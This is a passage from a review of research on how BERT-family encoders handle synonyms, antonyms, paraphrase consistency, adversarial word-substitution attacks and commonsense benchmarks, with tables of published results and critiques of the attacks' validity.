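In textual inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, built a test by taking sentences from the training set of SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs based on image captions, and replacing one word or short phrase in each to make the second sentence. The first sentence entails the second if the replacement is a synonym ("very unhappy" for "very sad") and contradicts it if the replacement is an opposite or a different thing of the same kind ("electric guitar" for "saxophone").

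All the replacement words occur in SNLI's training set, so a model can't fail just because a word is new to it. Three crowd workers labelled each pair. The final test has 8,193 pairs, of which 894 involve synonyms. The researchers estimate that people would get 94% of the test right.

They tested three networks that predate BERT and use static word vectors, along with a simple rule that looks up the two words in WordNet. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

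| Model | Original SNLI test | Synonym pairs | Antonym pairs | Whole new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 97.5 | 41.6 | 51.9 |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0 | 86.1 | 58.2 | 62.2 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 99.7 | 70.4 | 65.6 |
| WordNet rule | – | 70.5 | 95.5 | 85.8 |

Glockner and colleagues don't believe that the networks recognised synonyms, despite their high scores on the synonym pairs. Two sentences that share all their words but one look like an entailment, and a model that always answered "entailment" would do very well on the synonym pairs and very badly on the antonyms. A high score on the 894 synonym pairs would therefore mean little for any model, including BERT, unless it also did well on the antonyms.

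The networks learned about word pairs largely from labelled examples. ESIM was right 40% of the time on word pairs that appeared in no contradiction in the training set, 71% on pairs that appeared in one to four, and 98% on pairs that appeared in a hundred or more. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018), which ran two other networks on the same test, also suggests that similar training examples may explain high synonym scores, but does not check this.

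### Matching questions

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which tests language models the way engineers test software, with many small checks of single abilities. One set of checks covers Quora Question Pairs, the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned for this task, both score about 91% on its standard test.

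In the simplest synonym check, the researchers used templates to generate question pairs such as "How can I become more vocal?" and "How can I become more outspoken?". BERT wrongly treated 22.8% of these pairs as different questions, and RoBERTa 39.2%. The two questions in each pair share nearly all their words, so a model that relied on word overlap would pass. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes on Glockner and colleagues' synonym pairs.

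RoBERTa did not treat every changed word as important, since it called two questions the same 78% of the time when one asked whether someone was a photographer and the other asked whether the person was an accredited photographer. RoBERTa-base also found fewer synonyms than BERT-base in Kwon and colleagues' later fill-in-the-blank study, so its weaker result here may not be due to chance.

A second check replaces words with synonyms in real question pairs. The model fails if its answer changes and the predicted probability moves by more than 0.1. BERT failed on 13.1% of the pairs and RoBERTa on 12.7%. Swapping two neighbouring letters, as in a typing error, produced failure rates of 18.2% for BERT and 12.0% for RoBERTa, and changing a person's name in both questions produced 11.8% and 9.4%. Synonyms thus caused failures about as often as changes that require no knowledge of word meaning.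 The only failure the paper prints for this check is a change of spelling, from "organized" to "organised".

Opposites were much harder. BERT failed to match "more optimistic" with "less pessimistic" in 69% of such pairs, and RoBERTa failed every time.

### Pronoun problems

A Winograd problem asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy", "he" refers to the son, but if "weak" replaces "heavy", it refers to the man. In *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) altered 285 of these problems in seven ways that leave the right answer unchanged. In one version, they replaced both candidates with synonyms or, where the candidates were people's names, with other names of the same gender. They report a single score for the two kinds of replacement, so the figures don't measure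 the effect of synonyms alone.

Besides accuracy, they measured stability, the share of problems for which a model picks the same candidate before and after the change. The table shows both as percentages. Each human answer is the majority vote of three crowd workers.

| | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy after replacement | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 61.8 | 58.6 | 68.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 69.8 | 57.5 | 68.8 |
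| BERT, fine-tuned on pronoun problems | 72.3 | 70.9 | 86.0 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on pronoun problems | 88.4 | 89.1 | 96.1 |
| People | 97.9 | 96.1 | 96.1 |

BERT-large lost only 3 points of accuracy but changed its answers to almost a third of the problems. Since each problem has two candidates, every changed answer either corrects an error or creates one, and BERT's corrections nearly offset its new errors. RoBERTa-large changed 89 answers. Based on the published percentages, 62 of these were new errors and 27 were corrections.

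When replacing the candidates in a pronoun task with synonyms changes BERT's choice, not knowing the synonyms is probably not the main reason. To test a model without fine-tuning, the researchers put each candidate in the pronoun's place and compared the probabilities. BERT often preferred the same candidate even when a change in the deciding word made the other one correct. The probability it gave a candidate when that candidate was right correlated strongly (about 0.75) with the probability it gave when the candidate was wrong. If BERT's choice depends mostly on the candidates themselves, new candidates can easily change it, even when they mean the same as the old ones.

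When the researchers replaced names with names of the opposite gender, BERT kept 88% of its answers and RoBERTa only 61%. Much of RoBERTa's instability may therefore come from names, while BERT's more likely comes from the nouns.

The fine-tuned RoBERTa had trained on about 40,000 similar problems and was as stable as people when words were replaced with synonyms. A model can learn from those problems to use the deciding word, but not which words are synonyms. RoBERTa must therefore have been able to handle most of these replacements once it had learned the task.

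### The same fact in different words

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models give the same fact when the prompt is reworded. A model that completes "Seinfeld premiered on ___" with "NBC" should also complete "Seinfeld originally aired on ___" with "NBC". The paper's dataset, ParaRel, has 328 prompts for 38 relations, such as where a person was born or which company makes a product. Experts wrote or checked all the prompts, and graduate students who judged a sample agreed that the prompts were paraphrases in 95.5% of cases.

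The main results cover the 31 relations that allow only one right answer. For each relation, the model could choose only among answers that occur in the database, which makes the task easier. If a relation has n prompts, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and

consistency = (pairs of prompts that receive the same answer) / (all pairs of prompts)

counted over all the facts for that relation and then averaged over relations. An answer doesn't have to be right to be consistent. The table shows the results in per cent.

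| Model | Accuracy on one standard prompt | Consistency | Right on every prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 45.8 | 58.5 | 27.0 |
| BERT-large | 48.1 | 61.1 | 29.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0 | 52.1 | 16.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.2 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| ALBERT-base | 29.8 | 49.8 | 16.7 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7 | 52.1 | 23.8 |
| Always the most common answer | 23.1 | 100.0 | 23.1 |

Even BERT-large gave different answers to about four in ten pairs of prompts. Consistency varied between relations, from 92% for capital cities to 44% for ownership. It was higher for facts that BERT-large got right with at least one prompt (65%) than for facts it never got right (48%), so some of the inconsistency comes from guessing.

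BERT was more consistent than RoBERTa, although RoBERTa-large did better on most of the fill-in-the-blank tests for synonyms. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT was more consistent because Wikipedia, the source of many of the facts tested, makes up most of its training text but only a small part of RoBERTa's. They give the same explanation for ALBERT, but it is less convincing there because ALBERT's developers trained it mainly on BERT's corpus.

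ParaRel's prompts differ in grammar as well as vocabulary. To separate the two, the researchers looked at pairs of prompts that have the same key words and the same grammatical link between subject and answer, and differ only in details such as tense or word order. BERT-large's consistency on these pairs was 79%. This figure is not directly comparable with 61% because the pairs come from a different mix of relations, but BERT still often changes its answer when no synonym is involved.

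More pretraining text improved consistency, though not steadily. Versions of RoBERTa trained on 10 million and 100 million tokens had a consistency of about 30%, and one trained on a billion tokens reached 51%, close to the standard RoBERTa-base. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) fine-tuned the same series of models on reasoning problems and found that both accuracy and consistency under paraphrase rose with every increase in pretraining text. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) translated ParaRel into 45 languages and found that two multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-R, came close to BERT's consistency in English but were considerably less consistent in other languages.

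Elazar and colleagues also trained BERT-base to be consistent by penalising it when its probabilities differed between paraphrases. After training on three relations, its consistency on 25 others rose from 58% to 64%. Ordinary masked language modelling on the prompts, without the penalty, produced nearly half of that gain. The improvement on these short factual prompts evidently didn't carry over to question answering. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, the more consistent BERT did no better than the original on Gan and Ng's paraphrased questions.

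### Attacks on text classifiers

The most dramatic results come from text classification. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, wrote a program called TextFooler that changes words in a text until a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers call this an adversarial attack. The program first deletes each word in turn and measures how much the model's probability for the correct label falls:

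importance(w) = p(correct label | full text) − p(correct label | text without w)

The program then takes the most important word and collects up to 50 possible replacements, its nearest neighbours among static word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It drops candidates that have the wrong part of speech or change the sentence's vector too much. If one of the remaining words makes the classifier fail, the program stops. Otherwise it keeps the word that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next most important word.

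BERT-base's accuracy on short movie reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5% when 17% of the words were changed. On news topics it fell from 94.2% to 12.5%, and on SNLI from 89.4% to 4.0%.

Jin and colleagues had people rate some of the altered texts as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 for movie reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. The judges also gave the altered text the same label as the original in 92% of cases for movie reviews and 85% for SNLI. These results suggest that the program had found real weaknesses, though the movie reviews came from an attack on an older network rather than on BERT.

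### Disagreement over the replacements

Other researchers looked at the same kind of text and disagreed. In one review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then changed its label from positive to negative, which seems reasonable given the new wording.

The example comes from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which argues that people asked whether two long texts are "similar" tend to say yes when only a few words differ. The study instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and those of an earlier attack averaged 2.70. A grammar checker found that half of TextFooler's texts had more errors than their originals. People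 shown a mix of real and altered movie reviews could tell them apart 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed people single replacements from four attacks on BERT, each with a few words of context. The raters scored, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the replacement preserved the meaning.

| Attack | Source of replacements | Average rating | Rated above 5 ("somewhat agree") |
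|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Adjusted static vectors | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's own predictions | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT's own predictions | 1.85 | 3% |

An attack usually changes several words, and Hauser and colleagues count it as valid only if every replacement is acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable replacements and p(i) the share of attacks that change i words, then

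share of valid attacks ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

If each word replacement has a 24% chance of being valid (q = 0.24), an attack that changes three words has only a 1.4% chance of being valid. This calculation leads to an estimate that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks don't preserve the meaning.

That estimate assumes replacements are independent and counts a long text as invalid if one word is poorly replaced, even if the text's overall verdict on a film is still clear. This is a fair test of whether BERT fails on synonyms, but a harsh one of whether it misreads a review. Human ratings also depend on the instructions. In a trial run, many of Hauser and colleagues' raters accepted "good" and "bad" as interchangeable until the researchers added a note that fitting the same context is not enough.

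Much of the trouble with WordNet comes from words having several senses. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS made in news texts to fool BERT. Only 20.2% matched the sense in the text, while 75.4% belonged to another sense of the word. They identified the senses with an automatic tool. Such tools make many errors (the one that Lin and colleagues used was right less than half the time), so the true share of matches could be noticeably different.

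Replacements from BERT's own predictions were even worse. When Chiang and Lee hid a word and took BERT's 30 most probable candidates, on average only 0.08 of them were synonyms in the right sense. This fits the results of fill-in-the-blank tests, since a word that suits the sentence often differs in meaning from the hidden word. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also found that a range of attacks often produced unnatural language and that the original label often no longer applied.

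### What remains of the drop

Morris and colleagues reran TextFooler with stricter limits. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the old and new words and 0.98 between the sentence vectors, and they rejected any replacement that their grammar checker flagged. The average rating for meaning rose to about 4, or "agree". The table shows the attack's success rate against BERT under these limits, in per cent. The last column is an estimate that applies this rate to the original accuracy that Jin and colleagues reported.

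| Dataset | Original accuracy | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, stricter limits | Estimated accuracy under the stricter attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short movie reviews | 86.0 | 86.6 | 10.6 | 77 |
| IMDB film reviews | 90.9 | 85.0 | 13.9 | 78 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.0 | 93.2 | 5.3 | 92 |
| SNLI | 89.4 | 94.5 | 7.2 | 83 |
| MultiNLI | 85.1 | 95.1 | 14.8 | 73 |

So the drop shrank from 75 points or more to roughly 5 to 13. The limit on word similarity accounted for most of this reduction. Without it, the success rate rose back to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar check changed it by less than two points.

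Hauser and colleagues also found a problem in TextFooler. It compared each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so the meaning could drift a little with every step. Correcting this alone reduced the success rate from 85% to 25% on news topics and from 90% to 49% on Yelp. Adding moderately stricter limits (0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences) reduced it further, to 8% on news topics and 11% on Yelp.

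Some of the remaining errors are not failures on synonyms. Chiang and Lee noticed that the stricter attack often just changes the form of a verb, and that the grammar checker misses most such errors. In sentences where they had deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs into the wrong form, it reported an average of 0.97 errors. Morris and colleagues' opening example changes "film" to "films", which is not a synonym. But Hauser and colleagues point out that limits as strict as 0.9 and 0.98 also exclude replacements that people consider valid, some of which might cause BERT to make errors. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower than the estimates in the table.

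### Average swaps and searched-for swaps

Even a perfect filter would leave a basic difference between these attacks and a test such as CheckList. Let S be the set of acceptable ways to replace words in a text. An average-case test picks replacements without consulting the model and measures

average-case error = share of the replacements in S that make the model wrong

A searched-for test tries many replacements and counts the text as a failure if

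at least one replacement in S makes the model wrong

The second number can be close to 100% even when the first is tiny. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of causing an error, the chance of at least one error in n attempts would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ. TextFooler queried BERT an average of 166 times per movie review, and 166 such attempts would give an 81% chance of an error. Real attempts aren't independent, and some of the queries only rank the words, but the program also keeps changes that lower the model's confidence, which makes an error easier to cause.

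Jin and colleagues also had TextFooler change the same share of words as in the full attack, but pick the words at random instead of by importance. BERT's accuracy was 68.3% on movie reviews, 80.8% on news topics and 59.2% on SNLI, compared with 11.5%, 12.5% and 4.0% under the full attack. The program still searched for the most damaging replacement for each word, so even these figures overstate the effect of ordinary synonyms.

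Hauser and colleagues tested something closer to an average case. They made eight versions of each text, replaced 40% of the content words in each with randomly chosen near neighbours, and added up BERT's outputs for the eight versions. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 87.9% on news topics and from 97.3% to 94.5% on Yelp. Combining eight versions evens out some errors, so accuracy on a single version would probably be lower. But people would replace far fewer words and choose better synonyms.

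The searches also tend to pick words that writers seldom use. In the news texts, the words that TextFooler removed had occurred a median of 736 times in the classifier's training data, compared with 18 times for the words it inserted. The new words were often relatively more common in texts with a different label. BERT's errors may therefore reflect what it learned about particular words during fine-tuning. Training on similar replacements reduced TextFooler's success rate from 85% to 52% on news topics and from 90% to 30% on Yelp, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy.

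Attacks that search for replacements that fool the model are the relevant test for a spam filter, because a spammer can keep trying until a message gets through, while the average case matters more for someone who happens to write "couch" instead of "sofa". QADS is also an average-case test, yet ELECTRA-large's performance dropped on it by an amount that TextFooler achieved only by searching for replacements, most of which were not synonyms.

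## Commonsense inference across the BERT family

Commonsense benchmarks test everyday inferences, such as inferring that a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because the trophy is too large. ELECTRA does better on most of these benchmarks than BERT and RoBERTa models of the same size, so its 22% on QADS probably isn't due to a general lack of common sense. The models also rank in a slightly different order on commonsense than on synonyms.

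### What the benchmarks ask

CommonsenseQA has about 12,000 questions with five possible answers each. Its creators built it from ConceptNet, as described in *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). They took a triple, which links a starting term to an end term through a relation, and looked up other concepts that have the same relation to the starting term. A crowd worker then wrote a question that the end term answers, with the other concepts as wrong answers, and added one more wrong answer. For example, the answer to "Where can you find all of space?" is "universe". Because the wrong answers are also related to the question, picking the most closely associated word often fails. People answer 88.9% of the questions correctly.

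WinoGrande is a much larger collection of Winograd-style problems, with a blank instead of a pronoun. In this form, the best-known Winograd problem is "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because the ___ is too large". The model has to choose between "trophy" and "suitcase".

In HellaSwag, a model reads a short text and must choose what happens next. One item describes a lit, carved pumpkin on a counter and then some carving supplies. In the correct ending, a woman cuts the top off the pumpkin and empties out the seeds. In one of the three wrong endings, she tapes the top shut and continues carving. A program wrote the wrong endings, and HellaSwag includes those that were hard for a classifier to reject. SWAG is an earlier and easier version.

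Researchers can test a pretrained model on such items directly, by inserting each candidate into the text and comparing the model's scores for the resulting texts, or they can first fine-tune it on thousands of labelled items. *Back to Square One* (2021) argues that labelled examples should teach a model only the format of the task, because a model trained on many of them can succeed by using accidental patterns in the data. For example, Abdou and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model on reworded Winograd problems, and fine-tuning had raised its score on the original problems by almost 19 points. Direct scoring avoids that risk, but its results depend heavily on how researchers turn the model's output into a choice.

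### Seven tests without fine-tuning

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-Trained Language Models*, scored BERT, RoBERTa, GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet directly on seven tests. XLNet is a transformer that learns to predict a text's words in many different orders. For a sentence S of n words, the score is

score(S) = (1/n) Σ log p(wₖ | contextₖ)

For GPT and GPT-2, a word's context is everything before it, while for the other models it is the rest of the sentence, with the word hidden. The model's answer is the candidate sentence with the highest score. Dividing by n keeps longer sentences from scoring lower just because they contain more words.

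In three of the tests, the answer choices differ by only a word or two. The model has to choose the right conjunction (such as "because" or "but"), resolve a Winograd problem, or prefer a sensible statement ("money can be used for buying cars") to a silly one ("buying stars"). In the others, the choices differ by a whole clause or sentence. These include SWAG and HellaSwag, a test of choosing why a statement makes no sense, and a test of choosing which unstated assumption an argument needs. The argument test has two versions because other researchers had found that models could solve the original from superficial cues and had added negated items to remove those cues. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

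| Test | Guessing | GPT-2 medium | BERT-base | BERT-large | XLNet-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 50.0 | 88.5 | 89.1 | 93.4 | 89.1 | 90.1 | 96.2 | 99.3 |
| Winograd problems | 50.0 | 56.8 | 52.3 | 62.5 | 63.6 | 62.3 | 69.4 | 92.0 |
| Sensible statements | 50.0 | 74.6 | 69.7 | 69.4 | 58.3 | 75.0 | 79.2 | 99.1 |
| Reasons | 33.3 | 38.5 | 41.9 | 44.4 | 39.4 | 42.3 | 51.2 | 97.5 |
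| SWAG | 25.0 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 69.6 | 66.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 | 88.0 |
| HellaSwag | 25.0 | 33.8 | 37.3 | 39.3 | 43.5 | 41.4 | 50.0 | 94.5 |
| Arguments, original | 50.0 | 46.2 | 47.7 | 46.8 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 60.6 | 90.9 |
| Arguments, cues removed | 50.0 | 52.7 | 50.3 | 51.7 | 57.0 | 53.7 | 59.9 | 90.9 |
| Average | 41.7 | 56.3 | 56.4 | 59.6 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 67.9 | 94.0 |

The last row averages the eight scores above it. The paper prints 56.5% for RoBERTa-base, which doesn't match that model's individual scores.

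RoBERTa-large did best on every test but scored 26 points below people on average. The gap was only 3 points on conjunctions but more than 40 on both HellaSwag and explaining why a statement makes no sense. On the argument test, BERT did no better than guessing.

Zhou and colleagues credit RoBERTa's lead to its larger training set, plausibly, but the kind of text may matter too. RoBERTa's corpus includes Stories, web pages that its compilers selected for their resemblance to Winograd problems. Zhou and colleagues also conclude that seeing the context on both sides of a word helps, since BERT-large beat the similarly sized GPT-2 medium in six of the eight rows despite being trained on less text.

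To find out whether longer chains of reasoning are harder, two annotators counted the logical steps in 100 items from each test, agreeing 93% of the time. One argument about comment sections needed three steps, because the reader has to combine two reasons for liking them with the fact that they distract from work to conclude that they have failed. After the researchers put all the tests on a two-choice scale, accuracy generally fell as the average number of steps rose, though SWAG and HellaSwag did not fit the pattern. This compares only a few whole tests, which also differ in subject, sentence length and how their creators made the wrong answers, so the number of steps may not explain why some tests are harder.

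### Paired items

Zhou and colleagues also made pairs of items in which a small change reverses the right answer. In one item, the model chooses between "People usually like wealth" and "People hardly like wealth". In its partner, "hate" replaces "like" in both sentences, so the one with "hardly" becomes the sensible choice. They made 75 pairs by each of four methods: adding words, deleting words, swapping two words and replacing words. A model counts as consistent on a pair if it gets both items right or both wrong, so random guessing would be consistent half the time.

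BERT-large and RoBERTa-large were each consistent on 56% of the pairs with swapped words. Both were consistent less often on the other pairs. BERT-large was consistent on 26% of the pairs with added words, 25% of those with deleted words and 24% of those with replaced words. The corresponding figures for RoBERTa-large were 29%, 33% and 42%.

A score far below 50% means that the model usually made the same choice both times although the right answer had changed. It also limits how accurate the model can have been. If c is the share of consistent pairs, the model got exactly one item right in each of the others, so

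accuracy ≤ c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2

BERT-large could have been right on at most 62% of the items with replaced words, and RoBERTa-large on at most 71%. Each percentage is based on only 75 pairs, but the shortfall is too large to be due to chance.

The wealth example replaces a word with its opposite. A model that barely distinguishes "like" from "hate" will tend to keep its choice after the replacement, and BERT often confused opposites with synonyms in the fill-in-the-blank tests. The example also depends on "hardly", and BERT handles negation badly. Either weakness could produce the error even if the model's knowledge about money had no gaps.

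### Scoring ELECTRA

Zhou and colleagues' method needs a probability for each word, which ELECTRA's main network, the discriminator, doesn't produce. Ni and Kao (2022), in *ELECTRA is a Zero-Shot Learner, Too*, instead insert each candidate in turn and ask the discriminator whether the word looks original. If r(c) is the probability it gives that candidate c is a replacement, then

p(c) = (1 − r(c)) / Σ (1 − r(c′))

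where the sum runs over all the candidates. To classify a film review, for example, they add "It was great" or "It was terrible" and choose the word that looks more original. ELECTRA-large averaged 8 points more than RoBERTa-large over 15 tasks, though none of them was a commonsense benchmark.

Peng, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Evaluate Confidence Instead of Perplexity for Zero-shot Commonsense Reasoning*, extended the idea to longer answers by combining the values for all n tokens:

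confidence = −(1/n) Σ log rᵢ

The fewer signs of replacement the discriminator finds, the higher the confidence. The argument for using this measure instead of word probabilities to test commonsense concerns synonyms. A masked language model's probabilities for a blank must add up to 1, so "couch" and "sofa" compete for probability. If "couch" is more common and gets most of it, the model will rate a true statement about a sofa as improbable. The discriminator avoids this competition because it judges each word separately.

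A calculation by Clark and colleagues suggests that this is largely right, though word frequency still plays some part. Suppose a word occurs in a given context with probability p, and ELECTRA's generator proposes it with probability g. A perfect discriminator would then rate the word as original with probability

D = p(a + g) / (ap + g)

where a is the number of unmasked tokens per masked one, about 5.7 in ELECTRA-base. If the generator's estimate is exact (g = p), this simplifies to (a + p)/(a + 1). Suppose "couch" has a probability of 0.6 and "sofa" 0.1. A masked language model would rate "couch" six times as high, but the discriminator would give them 0.94 and 0.87. For a word that the generator proposes 10% of the time but that really occurs there 0.1% of the time, D is only about 0.05. In theory, then, ELECTRA penalises words mainly when they look plausible to a small language model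 but rarely occur in such a context. That is close to what a wrong answer on a commonsense test looks like. Clark and colleagues caution that the real discriminator is far from perfect.

Peng and colleagues compared large models on eight question-answering benchmarks without fine-tuning. ARC contains school science questions, and COPA asks for the cause or effect of an event. StoryCloze asks for the ending of a short story, SocialIQA asks about social situations, and CosmosQA asks about causes and effects in a longer passage. The table gives percentage accuracy when the score covers both question and answer.

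| Benchmark | Guessing | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | ELECTRA-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 51.8 |
| ARC, easy | 25 | 37.2 | 37.7 | 51.7 |
| ARC, challenging | 25 | 24.7 | 31.9 | 38.4 |
| COPA | 50 | 64.2 | 75.2 | 78.4 |
| SWAG | 25 | 64.1 | 74.5 | 75.4 |
| StoryCloze | 50 | 61.2 | 71.7 | 77.1 |
| SocialIQA | 33 | 38.5 | 41.5 | 45.1 |
| CosmosQA | 25 | 29.6 | 36.5 | 44.3 |

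ELECTRA came first on all eight. RoBERTa-large is a fairer comparison than BERT-large, because its training used about as much computation as ELECTRA-large's, while BERT-large's used only about a sixteenth as much. Some of ELECTRA's lead comes from the scoring method. When the researchers scored only the words of the question, given each answer, RoBERTa rose to 45.7% on CommonsenseQA and BERT to 42.4%. ELECTRA's 12-point lead over RoBERTa halves if each model uses its best method. These figures can't fully separate the models' commonsense knowledge from how well each scoring method extracts it.

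### Learning from 32 examples

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting ELECTRA*, fine-tuned ELECTRA and RoBERTa on just 32 examples per task, too few to teach either model much about the world. With the best of several training methods for each model, ELECTRA-large scored 79.9% on HellaSwag and 96.0% on COPA, compared with 46.9% and 85.4% for RoBERTa-large. ELECTRA-large also led by about 8 or 9 points on StoryCloze and on PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge. Among the base models, RoBERTa was slightly ahead on COPA (78.1% against 76.7%) and behind on the other three tasks.

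Xia and colleagues suggest that antonyms are part of the reason. When they hid the word "terrible" in a sentence, RoBERTa often gave "great" a similar probability. ELECTRA's generator is also a masked language model, so it probably puts "great" into the text in such cases, and the discriminator then has to learn to identify it as a replacement. This would train ELECTRA to reject opposites in a way that BERT and RoBERTa are not trained to. However, the researchers did not examine the generator's replacements, and their evidence comes from film reviews and sentences containing these two words.

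### Commonsense and facts

Sreedhar and Srinath compared BERT and ELECTRA in *Trade-offs in Learning Commonsense vs Factual Knowledge with Pretrained Language Models*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison course report with some unfinished experiments. For commonsense, they used Zhou and colleagues' tests and fill-in-the-blank prompts from ConceptNet, such as "Joke would make you want to ___". For factual knowledge, they used three sets of prompts about details such as birthplaces and occupations. In both the base and large sizes, ELECTRA did better than BERT on commonsense and considerably worse on all three factual sets.

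They suggest that the pretraining tasks explain the difference. To predict the hidden word in "The capital of Germany is ___", BERT must have learned that the capital is Berlin. If ELECTRA's generator proposes cities in other countries, the discriminator can reject them because they aren't German, without having learned which German city is the capital.

The way they tested ELECTRA may also have lowered its factual scores. To get a word out of the discriminator, they adapted a method from Clark and colleagues, who solved the equation for D above to recover p:

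p = Dg / (a(1 − D) + g)

Clark and colleagues applied it only to the generator's 100 most probable words. The small generator may well leave out a correct but uncommon name, and the main network then can't choose it. Even on ordinary text, ELECTRA-base predicted fewer hidden words this way than BERT-base did (75.5% compared with 77.9%). But ELECTRA did better than BERT on the ConceptNet prompts, which need the same conversion, so the method can't be a handicap everywhere. It probably matters less when the answer is a common word like "laugh" than when it is a name like "Florence".

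Sreedhar and Srinath also tested BERT at intervals of 50,000 training steps. Its commonsense scores levelled off or fell somewhere between 400,000 and 600,000 steps, while its factual scores kept rising. Removing the smallest weights from the fully trained model damaged its factual knowledge more than its commonsense knowledge. They had not yet run the training-step experiment on ELECTRA, so they could not say whether its scores follow the same pattern.

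### Scores after fine-tuning

Few studies have fine-tuned all these models under the same conditions. The CommonsenseQA scores below come from Xu and colleagues, who ran each model three times and reported the best run. The SWAG scores come from *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021), which took the older models' results from earlier papers. MultiNLI, a test of textual inference, serves as a measure of general ability. All figures are percentage accuracy on development sets.

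| Model | CommonsenseQA | SWAG | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | – | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 76.7 | 89.9 | 90.2 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 81.2 | – | 90.6 |
| ELECTRA-base | 75.0 | – | 88.8 |
| ELECTRA-large | 81.3 | – | 90.9 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 84.6 | 93.4 | 91.8 |

The models rank in the same order on CommonsenseQA as on MultiNLI, which means that much of what CommonsenseQA measures after fine-tuning is general ability. But the gaps are larger on CommonsenseQA, where ELECTRA-large is almost 5 points ahead of RoBERTa-large, compared with less than a point on MultiNLI. ELECTRA-base, with 110 million parameters, scored higher than a fine-tuned GPT-3 with 175 billion, which scored 73.0%. The CommonsenseQA development set has 1,221 questions, so the standard error is about one point and ALBERT-xxlarge and ELECTRA-large are effectively tied.

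DeBERTaV3 was pretrained with replaced token detection, like ELECTRA, while the original DeBERTa was pretrained with masked language modelling. In *Solution of DeBERTaV3 on CommonsenseQA*, Peng, Li and Zhao (2022) fine-tuned both models. DeBERTaV3 raised accuracy from 76.5% to 84.1% in the large size and from 60.3% to 78.7% in the base size. They attribute the improvement to replaced token detection, but the two base models also differ in vocabulary, which grew from 50,000 to 128,000 tokens. The 18-point gain in the base size also far exceeds the gain of less than 2 points that He and colleagues report for the same pair on MultiNLI. The original DeBERTa-base may simply have trained badly with these fine-tuning settings.

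He and colleagues isolated the pretraining task in a smaller experiment, using the same text and number of steps for both versions. Replaced token detection raised MultiNLI accuracy by 2.5 points. They did not run a commonsense benchmark there, so the evidence that the task itself improves commonsense inference remains indirect.

The table omits Winograd problems because the published scores aren't comparable. On WNLI, a GLUE task made from such problems, Clark and colleagues list 65.1% for BERT, 89.0% for RoBERTa and 92.5% for ELECTRA. Standard fine-tuning rarely does better on this task than always giving the most common answer. For ELECTRA, they trained the discriminator to rate the right noun highly when it replaces the pronoun, and combined ten fine-tuned models. RoBERTa's developers had used a similar method. The jump from 65% to around 90% therefore comes largely from the change in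 task format.

### The benchmarks in 2026

In 2021, a system by Xu and colleagues scored 89.4% on the CommonsenseQA test set, slightly above the human score of 88.9%. It combined several encoders and gave them relevant ConceptNet triples, dictionary definitions and similar training questions. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, about the same as people. As of 2026, these benchmarks are mainly useful for comparing small or older models.

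Commonsense benchmarks would still be useful for comparing encoders, but encoder developers have largely moved on to other tests. ModernBERT's developers evaluated it on GLUE and on retrieving documents and code, not on CommonsenseQA, WinoGrande or HellaSwag. This choice suits how people now use encoders, but it means the commonsense comparison effectively ends with DeBERTaV3.

### Commonsense and synonym rankings

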